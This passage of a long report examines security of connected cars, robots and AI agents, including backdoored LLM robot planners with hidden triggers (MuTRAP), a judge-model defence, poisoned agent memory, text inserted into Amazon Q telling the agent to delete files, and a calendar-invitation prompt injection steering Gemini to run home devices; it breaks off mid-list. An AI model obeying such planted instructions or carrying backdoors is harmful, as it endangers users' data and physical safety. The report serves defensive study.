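| Model on a supplier's server | The supplier | The supplier can, but the machine can't check which weights produced a reply |
| System prompt | The maker | Yes |
| Plug-in | Its developer | Yes, and the agent can stay on a version someone has reviewed |
| Tool server | Whoever runs it | The tool's description, yes; what the server does with a request, no |
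| Stored memory | The agent, from things it reads | Copies can have versions, but a signature shows only that the agent wrote them |

The car industry's methods apply almost unchanged to the first row. Rollback protection may matter even more, since an older model could be easier to hijack with injected text. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* says that most organisations using AI-enabled robots check their networks and devices but do not verify the integrity of the weights. VicOne has a commercial interest in saying so, but checking a file's signature is easy enough that makers have little excuse not to do it.

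Memory is the hardest part to control this way. Suppose a home robot reads a false note and records that its owner wants the back door left unlocked. The entry would pass a signature check because the robot's own software wrote it. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory would remove the entry, but it would also remove everything the robot has legitimately learned since, and the owner would have to know roughly when the false entry was stored. Recording where each memory came from would help more than signing it.

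An incident in July 2025 shows how an agent's supplier can let an attacker in, though the agent did not control actuators. An outsider inserted text into Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that runs inside programmers' editors, and Amazon distributed it in an official release. The text told the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon replaced the release and said that an error in the inserted code had kept it from running. A signature would not have stopped the attack, because the text went out through Amazon's own release process.

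In September, Koi Security reported on a plug-in that let agents send email through the service Postmark. Someone unconnected with Postmark had published it, and it worked properly for many versions before an update made it send a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Users who stayed on an earlier version were safe, unlike the Jeep owners who were at risk because they delayed updating. It is probably wiser to review each update to a plug-in from an unknown developer before accepting it, but with a security patch from the maker, delay is usually the bigger danger.

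For each of these parts, a maker could also keep the records that Regulation 156 requires. Most entries would be easy to fill in, except the one about which functions the update may affect. The maker could list just the heating for a new heating plug-in, but to be safe it would have to list everything the agent can do for new model weights.

### A genuine model with a hidden backdoor

Even if every file is signed and current, the model may contain a backdoor its maker doesn't know about. A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular input, called a trigger. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with robot planners. In its scenario, many robots share a general language model on a central server, and each kind of robot has a small add-on that adapts the model to its tasks. The attacker helps prepare the add-on but can't tamper with the central model or the robot's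 hardware.

The team built such planners on seven openly available models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, and gave each planner two triggers. With a trigger present, they produced the attacker's harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, they behaved safely in at least 99.4% of cases.

Ordinary testing would have raised little suspicion. In a household simulator, five of the backdoored planners did six chores, such as turning on a light or reading a book, and on average succeeded slightly more often than clean versions. One had a success rate of 70.7%, compared with 68.8% for its clean version. Success rates on individual chores were sometimes much higher or lower than the clean versions', but a buyer who never sees the clean version can't make that comparison.

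The researchers also ran a backdoored planner on a real robot arm, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand on a table. When they asked it to serve an apple and included the trigger in the request, the arm picked up the knife and cut the toy hand.

If the company that prepared the add-on had signed it, the signature would have been valid and the add-on would have passed every check in the update process. The signature would still have stopped anyone else from swapping the file later, and investigators could have used it to identify whose add-on it was.

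Testers might do better by copying the Impala researchers, who sent random messages to the brake controller. In versions with ten triggers, words that were not triggers still set off the harmful plan up to 2.5% of the time. At that highest rate, if each attempt is independent, a tester who tried 100 unusual words in the right place would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of seeing the plan at least once. A careful attacker could presumably reduce that rate, and random words would not reveal a trigger that is an object in front of the camera. VicOne cites research in which backdoors with physical triggers worked up to 97% of the time on some vision-language-action models.

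Another defence is to judge the robot's plans instead of its model. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to read each plan and decide whether it is malicious. The same group presented this defence at the same robotics conference, IROS 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*). They tested it on household plans with harmful actions inserted, sometimes spread out among many harmless ones. In one example, a robot pours detergent into a glass and, several steps later, empties the glass into the coffee maker.

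The results depended heavily on which model judged the plans. When the models read a whole plan at once, the best of the six caught about 96% of the malicious plans and the worst about 51%, and at least 90% of the plans they flagged were malicious. Judging one action at a time helped the weaker models but led some of the stronger ones to flag too many harmless actions. One flagged so many, such as a robot walking towards a trash can, that only 69% of its alarms were correct. The proportion of correct alarms would be far lower in a real home, where nearly every plan is harmless.

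The experiment assumes that the judge is trustworthy, but the judge is also a model that somebody trained and distributed. If a maker gets the judge and the planner from different suppliers, an attacker would at least have to compromise both.

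## Cars and robots commanded through their makers' servers

An attacker who gets into a maker's back end can send cars genuine commands without changing their software. In *Hacking Two Automakers*, published on 7 November 2026, the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry describe doing this with two carmakers' systems. They got their own code running on the servers that handled both makers' customer logins, which let them open a valid session for any customer whose account those servers managed. If the customer had a connected car, the session gave the researchers the same control over it as the owner's phone app.

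### A genuine command from the wrong person

Shah and Curry took over the system that checks who is requesting a command before the back end sends it. They changed the email address and password on a customer's account, logged in as that customer and sent commands. The car received these commands from the maker's servers, over the usual channel, on behalf of the account it belonged to, so code signing, a gateway and signed CAN messages would all have let them through.

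In their test, the researchers unlocked the car, started and stopped the engine, and locked the doors again while the owner stood next to them, according to The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026). Depending on the model and subscription, the apps could also show the car's location, mileage and tire pressure, sound the horn and flash the hazard lights. None of these functions steers or brakes the car, so this access would have been more useful to a thief or a stalker than to someone who wanted to cause a crash.

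An owner would have noticed little, because the new password didn't log them out of the app and the researchers could send the account's alerts to their own phone.

Both makers ran their logins on ForgeRock, identity software now owned by Ping Identity. An administrators' console on the servers still accepted its default password, although ForgeRock advises operators in its security guide to remove or protect the console. The makers had put a filter in front of the console to keep the public out, but the filter and the server behind it interpreted some requests differently, so the researchers could get a request past the filter. The Impala's modem flaw similarly involved two pieces of software that worked separately but were built on different assumptions about what could pass between them.

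### Two investigations, months apart

There were two investigations, which is why some accounts date the work to early 2026 and others to July. Shah and Curry date the American investigation to early 2026, and The Hacker News dates the tests in that investigation to February. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, describes separate work that he and Curry did in July on a carmaker's Australian systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, reports that the two attacks together covered cars in Australia, the United States and Canada.

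The Australian attack could start from just a number plate. The researchers first found a tool for the carmaker's staff that could look up customers, add a second user to an account and switch on features in a car. The tool had few restrictions, but it couldn't control a car remotely. To get remote control, the researchers spent two weeks on the login system, where they used administrator credentials meant for a test system that someone had left in publicly downloadable code. Keeping remote control out of the staff tool was sensible, but here it only delayed the attack.

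Both makers repaired the American flaws about two hours after the report and replaced the affected credentials. They could act so quickly because they only had to change their own servers. General Motors, which had to get new software into millions of cars, took nearly five years to repair the Impala's flaws.

The two hours cover only the time from the report to the repair, and the default password may have been in place for years. Mascellino notes that neither account covers whether the researchers looked for signs of malicious use. Shah gives no repair date for the Australian systems, which, according to The Hacker News, served the same brands. If so, the makers fixed one flaw within hours but months later still had serious weaknesses in the same kind of system in another country.

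The makers asked the researchers not to name them. Curry writes that he would normally fight such a request, but he didn't want to make the companies divert staff at a busy time for security. That is a weaker reason than the Impala researchers had in 2010, when naming GM could have led attackers to cars that nobody could yet repair. Curry's reason would be stronger if the Australian flaws were still open. Owners don't know that the flaws affected them, so they don't know to ask whether anyone has tampered with their accounts.

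### Staff accounts that reach every car

Curry and his collaborators had already found ways to control cars from ten other brands, including Honda, Ford and Kia. The closest precedent is the Subaru hack that Curry describes in *Hacking Subaru* (January 2025). He and Shah first examined the company's customer app and found that its permission checks worked well. They then found a website for employees, where a flaw let them take over a staff member's account.

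From that account, the researchers could locate, lock, unlock, start and stop practically any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They needed only a license plate, or a last name and ZIP code, to find a particular customer. The site also held a year of location history for each car, with about 1,600 positions for Curry's mother's Impreza. A friend let them add themselves as users of her car and unlock it. She received no message about either step.

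Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after the report. Curry thought the larger problem was how much the staff could do. He writes that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off an alarm, because that is part of the job. Dealers may have similar power. *Unexpected Connections*, a 2025 DEF CON talk, described flaws in a large carmaker's dealer platform that let an attacker create a national administrator account. A maker that tests only its customer app may therefore miss weaker security in its staff and dealer systems.

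### What 413 reported flaws can show

Shah says his background is in breaking into web applications, so it isn't surprising that he finds flaws there. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes a broader study, in which researchers from the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology collected 413 reported flaws in car-related software from January 2022 to September 2024. They took the records from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue, and checked them against other security sources.

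Such a collection takes a lot of judgement to compile, as an earlier study by two members of the team shows. For *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, Basu and Staron (2025) searched the same database for carmakers' names and other car terms, adjusting the search so that "car" wouldn't match "card". They then read the results, removed entries that used "vehicle" in some other sense, and assigned each flaw by hand to one of eight categories, such as telematics or external applications.

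In the newer study, external applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8%. *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) reports that the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade. About 45% of the 413 flaws were rated high severity, according to *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026). A separate count, *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026), placed 321 flaws, or 49.5% of its total, outside the vehicle, including 245 in cloud platforms.

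The trend is probably real, but the percentages need careful reading. The earlier study counted parking, car rental, dealership and insurance systems as software outside the car, and many of these presumably can't send commands to a car. A category's share can also grow because another category shrinks. Reports about chips and embedded software fell from 334 in 2019 to 22 in 2023, and the 2019 peak came largely from reports about Qualcomm chips. Reports about external applications did rise, from an average of 16 a year in 2018–2021 to 65 a year in 2022 and 2023. The counts also depend on how the researchers select records, since the earlier study's yearly figures total about 530 flaws for the period in which the newer one found 413.

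The study cannshow how many cars could be hacked. Srijita Basu, its lead researcher, told Öz that not every reported flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls. Only 17 car-related flaws from those years appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used.

The count may also miss cases like the ones Shah and Curry found. The database mainly lists flaws in products that many organisations install, so a default password on one carmaker's own server might never get an entry. The count also weights every flaw equally, whether it exposes one car's radio or every customer's account.

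### One server, a whole fleet

Connected machines usually open a connection to their maker's servers and keep it open. This helps protect a car from strangers who try to connect to it directly, as Miller and Valasek did with the Jeep. But the servers must accept requests from customers anywhere, so some part of the system, as Shah puts it, "has to be reachable from the internet". An intruder who takes over the right part can use the connections to all the machines at once.

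One example involving an AI agent is Eiliko, a toy robot from Energize Lab that uses a language model to produce its speech. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), summarising an investigation that The Verge published in October, reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of about 68,000 robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

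A reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He then remotely changed the robot's memory and the way its model responded. The robot called the reporter by the wrong name and said that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. It still advised against getting into a stranger's car when asked, so some of its safeguards survived. In a later test, it spoke sexually explicit, coercive commands.

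Azdoufal said that an attacker could make such changes to every robot at the same time. TechSpot reported that Energize Lab would not answer questions about the findings.

A change to an agent's memory or standing instructions can affect everything it does afterwards, even after the attacker disconnects, whereas a forged unlock command opens one car once. The harm demonstrated with Eiliko came through speech, which is already serious in a child's bedroom. The same kind of access to a robot that cooks or carries things could also change how it moves around people.

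Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a related weakness in Shark's robot vacuums. Each vacuum identified itself to Shark's cloud service with a digital certificate, but anyone with one vacuum's certificate could also command others in the same cloud region. In 24 hours, a researcher known as tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of them gave replies linked to the command feature. SharkNinja fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

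In all these cases, the researchers controlled very few machines and inferred the rest:

| Case | What the researchers controlled | What they believed they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Two carmakers, US tests | A test car, with its owner present | Connected cars on any account the servers managed |
| Subaru | A friend's car, with her permission | Practically every connected Subaru in three countries |
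| Shark | A second vacuum the researcher had bought | Other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region |
| Energize Lab | One reporter's robot | The whole fleet of about 68,000 |

The inference is reasonable, because a server that fails to check one customer's machine will probably fail to check the next one. Testing it on strangers' cars and toys would have been indefensible. But an attacker who can reach any machine can't necessarily command all of them within a few minutes, and the maker has some control over how many can be commanded in that time.

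### Limits on what the back end can order

The useful safeguards are mostly the same for cars and household robots, but UN Regulation 155 requires only carmakers to consider threats to their back-end servers.

For every command, the server should check that the login or certificate being used is allowed to control that machine. Such a check would have stopped anyone from using one Shark vacuum's certificate to command another. In the same month, the robot maker Unitree added a missing ownership check to its cloud service. The check would not have stopped Shah and Curry in the American case, because they logged in as the car's rightful owner.

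If credentials expire within minutes, an intruder who copies an owner's session can use it only briefly. The administrator credentials in the Australian code still worked when the researchers found them, and anyone who looked could find them. Test systems should have separate credentials that the real systems reject. Expiry offers little protection once an intruder controls the login server, though, because that server can issue new credentials.

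Limits on bulk commands slow an attack down. Suppose a maker has a million connected cars, and each owner sends two commands a day. That is about 23 commands a second on average, so the maker might set a limit of 50 to allow for busy mornings. An intruder who used the spare 27 a second could still reach every car in about ten hours:

1,000,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 37,000 seconds

Ten hours may be enough for staff to notice remote commands and switch them off, if someone is watching and has the authority to switch them off.

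A limit on how many commands each login can send works better against a hijacked staff account, since an employee who helps 50 customers a day has no reason to unlock 5,000 cars. It does nothing against an intruder who can log in as any customer, because each account needs to send only one command. To catch that intruder, the maker would have to notice a pattern across accounts, such as thousands of customers changing their email addresses in the same hour. Some changes legitimately go to a whole fleet, such as new standing instructions for a robot's model. The maker can require two employees to approve these changes and send them to a small group of machines first.

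### Confirmation that the server can't give

All of these checks run on the maker's servers, so someone who controls the servers may be able to turn them off. A check in the machine itself can still work in that case. For example, a car could require someone to sit inside with the key and press a button before it accepts a new user. That would have stopped Shah and Curry from adding themselves to their friend's Subaru remotely.

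Requiring a button press inside the car would make remote unlocking pointless. Instead, the owner could register their phone with the car while sitting inside. The phone would sign each command with a secret key, and the car would check the signature. The back end would only relay the command, so taking over the customer's account would no longer be enough to unlock the car.

A PIN offers little protection if the maker keeps a copy. Subaru's app sent a PIN with its unlock command, but a hijacked staff account could look up customers' PINs.

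The signed command is less convenient for customers. Someone who loses a phone has to go back to the car with the key to register a new one, and the maker's call centre can't unlock the car for a driver who has left the key inside. A maker may decide to keep letting its call centre unlock cars, but an intruder could then do the same through the call centre's systems.

A robot whose planner runs on the maker's servers is harder to protect this way, because even its ordinary movements depend on outside commands, and nobody would confirm each one. The robot could still require a button press before rare and sensitive changes, such as giving a remote person access to its camera or replacing its standing instructions. It could also enforce a few fixed limits itself, as most of the Jeep's control units did.

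### Records of who commanded what

A useful log records which login sent which command to which machine, when, and from where. The maker should copy it at once to a separate system that the login servers can add to but can't edit. Shah and Curry could run their own code on the login servers, and an intruder with that much control might alter any records stored there.

Owners need some of this information too. If someone changes the email address on an account, the maker should send a notice to the old address. The car could also list recent remote commands on its screen, so owners would see them even if an attacker had redirected their phone alerts. Such notices would have given Subaru's customers a chance to spot a new user they hadn't approved.

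Logs also matter after a flaw is fixed, when customers want to know whether anyone other than the researchers had already exploited it. Curry writes that nobody exploited the Subaru flaw maliciously, a claim that only Subaru's own records could establish. Customers of the two unnamed carmakers have no such assurance.

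## Unitree robots and the product rules that apply to them

The Chinese company Unitree Robotics makes robot dogs, such as the Go1, Go2 and B2, and humanoids, such as the G1 and H1. They are cheap for what they do. The basic G1, for example, costs about $13,500. In 2025, 74% of Unitree's humanoids went to universities, research institutions and individual developers, according to a Tech Times report summarised in Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026).

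Security researchers can also afford Unitree's robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, gives this as a main reason for their attention to the company. Unitree's long record of published flaws is therefore weak evidence that its robots are less secure than other makers'. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree's G1 used fixed encryption keys and continuously sent sensor data to outside servers, but he also called its security architecture the most mature he had observed in commercial robotics. Unitree says it does not collect private data without authorization.

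### A remote connection that Go1 owners didn't know about

In March 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre revealed that the Go1 came with an undocumented remote-access service that started whenever the robot was switched on. Anyone with a valid key could connect to the service over the internet. They could see where a robot was and watch its cameras without logging in, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). A key holder could also control the robot's movements if the owner had not changed the factory password. 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were still active, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*.

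The researchers had told Unitree of their suspicions through Twitter in December 2023. Unitree revoked the key in March 2025, two days after the researchers went public, according to the timeline in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, the Texan hacker group that registered the flaw. The service stayed on the robots, and AHA! advised owners to disable it because the problem would return if Unitree issued another key.

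Unitree told Axios that hackers had illegally obtained the key, that the company had shut the service down, and that newer models were unaffected. But *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology, found the same flaw in a Unitree robot dog a year later. He may have found only the leftover software, which would fit Unitree's statement.

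Makris could not tell whether Unitree had built a backdoor on purpose or been careless. The difference is small for an owner, since a stranger with the key could get in either way.

### From Bluetooth range to full control

Makris and Finisterre published a more serious flaw, which they called UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi, and it let an attacker within about 30 metres take complete control of a Go2, B2, G1 or H1. The robots all relied on the same built-in keys, which Makris had published in July, so they could not use the keys to verify who was connecting. The flaw affected both robot dogs and humanoids because the four models share firmware, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record in the catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency.

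In their published demonstration, the researchers only restarted the robot. Makris warned that an attacker could also plant a program that blocked new firmware without the owner's knowledge. An over-the-air fix might then never reach robots that were already infected.

The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after the flaw was public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. A year later, independent researchers had not documented a public patch, according to the Tech Times report. This evidence is second-hand, and Unitree may have repaired some robots quietly, as it did with the Go1's key.

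The next disclosure, in August 2026, went better. Olivier Laflamme described two flaws in the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the basic G1. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), each flaw gave him root access (unrestricted control) on the robot's "Locomotion PC", the computer that runs its movement, cameras and speakers.

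One attack worked from the same local network as the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) attributes it to a service that required no login, a poorly protected fixed key and a fault in the chat feature's upload function. The other worked from Bluetooth range and, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), required no pairing or credentials. In practice, Laflamme needed a key for that robot, but Unitree's cloud service gave it to any account holder who asked, without checking ownership.

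Unitree added that check in July, before the disclosure. Since then an attacker has needed an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier. The fix stops people from collecting keys but may not protect robots whose keys were already taken. Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. He praised the company's security team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in rewards for his reports.

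The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published two other records in February 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), several versions of the Go2's firmware accepted messages from the local network without checking the sender, which let an attacker run code on the robot. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), Unitree encrypted its firmware updates, but an attacker could obtain the key and alter an update that the robot would then trust. The second flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling at the time.

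Researchers have confirmed some repairs to the company's online services, but there seems to be no independent confirmation of any repair to the robots' own software:

| Disclosed | Models | Attacker's position | Control obtained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Go1 | Anywhere, with a key | Cameras and location; movement too with the factory password | Key revoked, service left on the robot |
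| September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Bluetooth range | Complete | Announced, not confirmed |
| February 2026 | Go2 | Same local network | Running the attacker's code | Unclear |
| February 2026 | All models then on sale | Able to get an altered update onto the robot | Running altered firmware | Unclear |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU | Same local network | Complete, on the movement computer | Firmware released, not checked |
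| August 2026 | G1 EDU | Bluetooth range | Complete, on the movement computer | Cloud check confirmed, firmware not checked |

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another flaw in the Go2, published on 24 October and rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Nobody was known to have exploited it.

### The same mistakes as in early connected cars

Most of these flaws resemble what Miller and Valasek found in the Jeep. The Jeep's radio accepted outside commands without a login, and the Go2 and G1 EDU accepted messages from the local network without one. The G1 EDU's chat feature gave attackers one more thing to exploit, but Laflamme didn't have to fool a language model.

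Shared secrets are also an old problem, as the cloned car remote controls showed. With UniPwn, an attacker only had to take apart one robot or read Makris's post to learn the secret. The encrypted updates had a similar weakness. Unlike a digital signature, encryption with a key that outsiders can obtain doesn't prove who made an update.

The barrier between the network and the motors seems even weaker in the G1 EDU than in the Jeep. Miller and Valasek had to replace the software on a second chip before they could send messages to the Jeep's brakes. On the G1 EDU, the faulty Bluetooth setup code ran on the computer that controls movement, so an attacker who exploited it was already on that computer. Controllers in the robot's joints may still reject some commands, and it is unclear how much force a hijacked G1 could use.

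The remedies are familiar too. A robot could open its Bluetooth setup only for two minutes after someone presses a button on its body, in line with the Impala researchers' advice on Bluetooth pairing. Each robot should have its own key, and the radio could sit on a separate chip that passes on only a Wi-Fi name and password, as plain data. These measures cost little compared with a humanoid's motors.

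### Can one robot infect another?

According to IEEE Spectrum, Makris and Finisterre claimed that UniPwn could spread by itself, with an infected robot finding others in Bluetooth range and taking them over. Laflamme tested the idea with his own attack, but only on two G1 robots in one room, and Unitree's July fix blocks that exact method. The evidence therefore supports spread from one robot to the next under test conditions, but there is no public report of an outbreak.

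The Impala and Jeep researchers had already described attacks that could spread by themselves. Sprint's network block could stop the spread between Jeeps, but no operator can block an attack between two robots that connect directly over Bluetooth. The maker has to repair each robot, or somebody has to switch off its Bluetooth.

Distance is the main protection for now. An infection grows only if each infected robot reaches, on average, more than one clean robot. A G1 that is the only robot in a house will probably reach none. In a lab with ten of them, the first could infect the other nine, but the infection would then stop unless someone moved an infected robot within range of others. The danger will grow as companies put many identical robots in the same warehouse.

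### Robot flaws beyond Unitree

In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. The security firm VicOne helped to build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these results from its first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

- Attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79%) over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required touching the hardware.
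- Of 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65%) were exploitable over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- There was confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (50%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- The group judged that 81 of the 255 (32%) could have serious effects on physical safety.

Researchers tend to look for flaws they can exploit remotely, so the first two figures are probably higher than they would be for all robot flaws. The third may make repairs look rarer than they are, since makers can fix flaws without announcing it. Still, a buyer who reads about a flaw has about an even chance of finding confirmation that the maker fixed it, which is poor for a machine that can injure people by falling on them.

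Expensive robots have such flaws too. INCIBE published three in the controller app of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot the American company Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. Anyone connected to the robot's Wi-Fi could steer it and watch its cameras without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix.

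### Who has to repair a robot in Europe?

In 2025, much of the work fell to owners. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to put Unitree robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth, but added: "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." EU law is moving the duty to makers in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Security requirements for internet-connected radio equipment |
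| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network, but not cars that fall under type approval. From December 2027, a maker must not sell a product with known exploitable flaws. It must protect the product against unauthorized access, ship it with secure settings, and provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. These duties also cover cloud services that the maker provides and that the product needs for one of its functions, so they would probably apply to Unitree's missing ownership check.

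The maker must also have a contact point for people who find flaws and a policy for handling their reports. In 2025, Unitree stopped corresponding with researchers in July and announced fixes in September, which would be hard to defend under that rule.

For most products the maker checks its own compliance, and there is no equivalent of the type approval that cars need. Authorities can later order a repair, a withdrawal from sale or a recall, and fines go up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Importers also have duties, which matters when the maker is in China, because an authority in Berlin can act against the importer much more easily than against the maker.

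The Act's main weakness is its treatment of robots already in use. Apart from the reporting duty, it applies to a robot supplied before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies the robot after that date. A lab that bought a G1 in 2026 therefore has no right to five years of updates. Under the reporting duty, which also covers older products, a maker must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. But it doesn't have to report a flaw that only researchers have used. On the public evidence, Unitree did not have to report the Go2 flaw of October 2026.

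The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is meant to prevent injuries. A machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and the machine must not become dangerous when another device is connected to it. The maker must protect the software that safety depends on, and the machine must record interventions in that software. Such a record might have exposed the kind of program Makris described, if the intruder couldn't erase the record.

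A robot that secretly films its owner but moves safely could pass the security parts of this regulation. There may also be disputes about which robots it covers, because it excludes household appliances that fall under certain other EU rules, and a maker could argue that a robot sold for folding towels is such an appliance. If a machine did not comply when it was sold, the maker must correct, withdraw or recall it. But the regulation sets no minimum period for security updates, so the Cyber Resilience Act will matter more to the owner of a three-year-old robot.

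A new Product Liability Directive also gives makers a financial reason to fix security flaws. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It can hold a maker liable for injuries that a missing security update caused, so it helps only after someone has been hurt.

### Standards for robots that can fall over

These laws set goals, and engineers usually turn to standards for the details. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. It was written for factories, where a fence or a sensor can keep people away from the machine. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but its 2014 edition deals mainly with accidents.

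Neither fits a walking robot well. The usual response to danger is to cut the power, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto a person. An attacker who can trigger the emergency stop can therefore cause harm, and the first Vision 60 flaw gave access to that command. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until such a standard is in use, each maker has to decide how its robots should respond safely to a suspected hijacking. Sitting down slowly is probably better than switching off, if the attacker can't access the software that does it.

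### What US law offers

The strongest American measure restricts sales. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026), the telecoms regulator, stopped authorizing new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and robot dogs. National security agencies had concluded that outsiders could use such robots for surveillance or "remotely commandeer" them. Their evidence included the Go1 backdoor and UniPwn, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the action was preventive and that the FCC named no known campaign of attacks.

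The notice that the FCC (2026) published covers robots by place of production, whoever makes them, contrary to some reports that the regulator had put Unitree on its list. To escape the ban, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029 (Sidley, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, 2026). Other makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. The law firm Wiley reports in *Covered List Roundup* that the FCC has since granted its first robotics waiver.

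This is a crude way to prevent hijacking. A robot built in Ohio with no login would pass the test, while a well-secured one from South Korea would need an exemption. The test does address the risk that a foreign government could force a maker to misuse its own access, which better passwords can't prevent. But shops can still sell the models that the FCC had already approved, and owners can keep using them despite their flaws.

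The ban also nearly prevented makers from fixing those flaws, because under rules in force since December 2025, the listing would have barred even security patches for approved robots. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended that restriction the same day, until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver allows makers to send software repairs but doesn't require them to, and Sidley notes that it excludes hardware changes. Congress or the FCC should make the permission permanent, since a robot bought in 2026 may well still be in use in 2029.

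Other laws fill only part of the gap. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020, which for many devices means a unique password or one the owner must set before first use. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose poor security is unfair or deceptive to consumers. Neither gives the owner of a hijackable robot a clear right to a repair.

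As of early December 2026, no authority anywhere appears to have ordered the recall of a robot over a security flaw. US law may already allow such an order, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission can require a company to repair, replace or refund a consumer product whose defect creates a substantial risk of injury. A flaw that lets a stranger move a 35-kilogram humanoid could plausibly qualify, though a model sold mainly to laboratories might not count as a consumer product. There is a precedent outside the car industry, where the US Food and Drug Administration treated a 2017 security update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers as a recall even though it knew of no patient harmed by an attack.

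## The calendar invitation that worked a smart home through Gemini

In 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used calendar invitations to open the windows, switch on the lights and start the boiler in an apartment. Google's assistant Gemini read the invitations and operated the devices with its user's permissions. Unlike the people who took over Unitree's robots, the researchers didn't need a faulty Bluetooth radio or a leaked key. The three, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, attacked only their own accounts and devices.

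Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, cites the Impala and Jeep research, and they hoped it would be a similar wake-up call for the makers of AI assistants. They presented it that August at the Black Hat security conference, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025).

### From the calendar to the boiler

The version of Gemini they tested was made up of several agents. One model, the orchestrator, talked to the user, planned the work and called on specialised agents for the calendar, email, the phone's apps and Google Home, which controls household devices. The boiler attack had three steps:

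1. The attacker sent the victim an invitation whose title contained instructions for the model.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming meetings. The calendar agent fetched them and passed the list, including the attacker's title, to the orchestrator.
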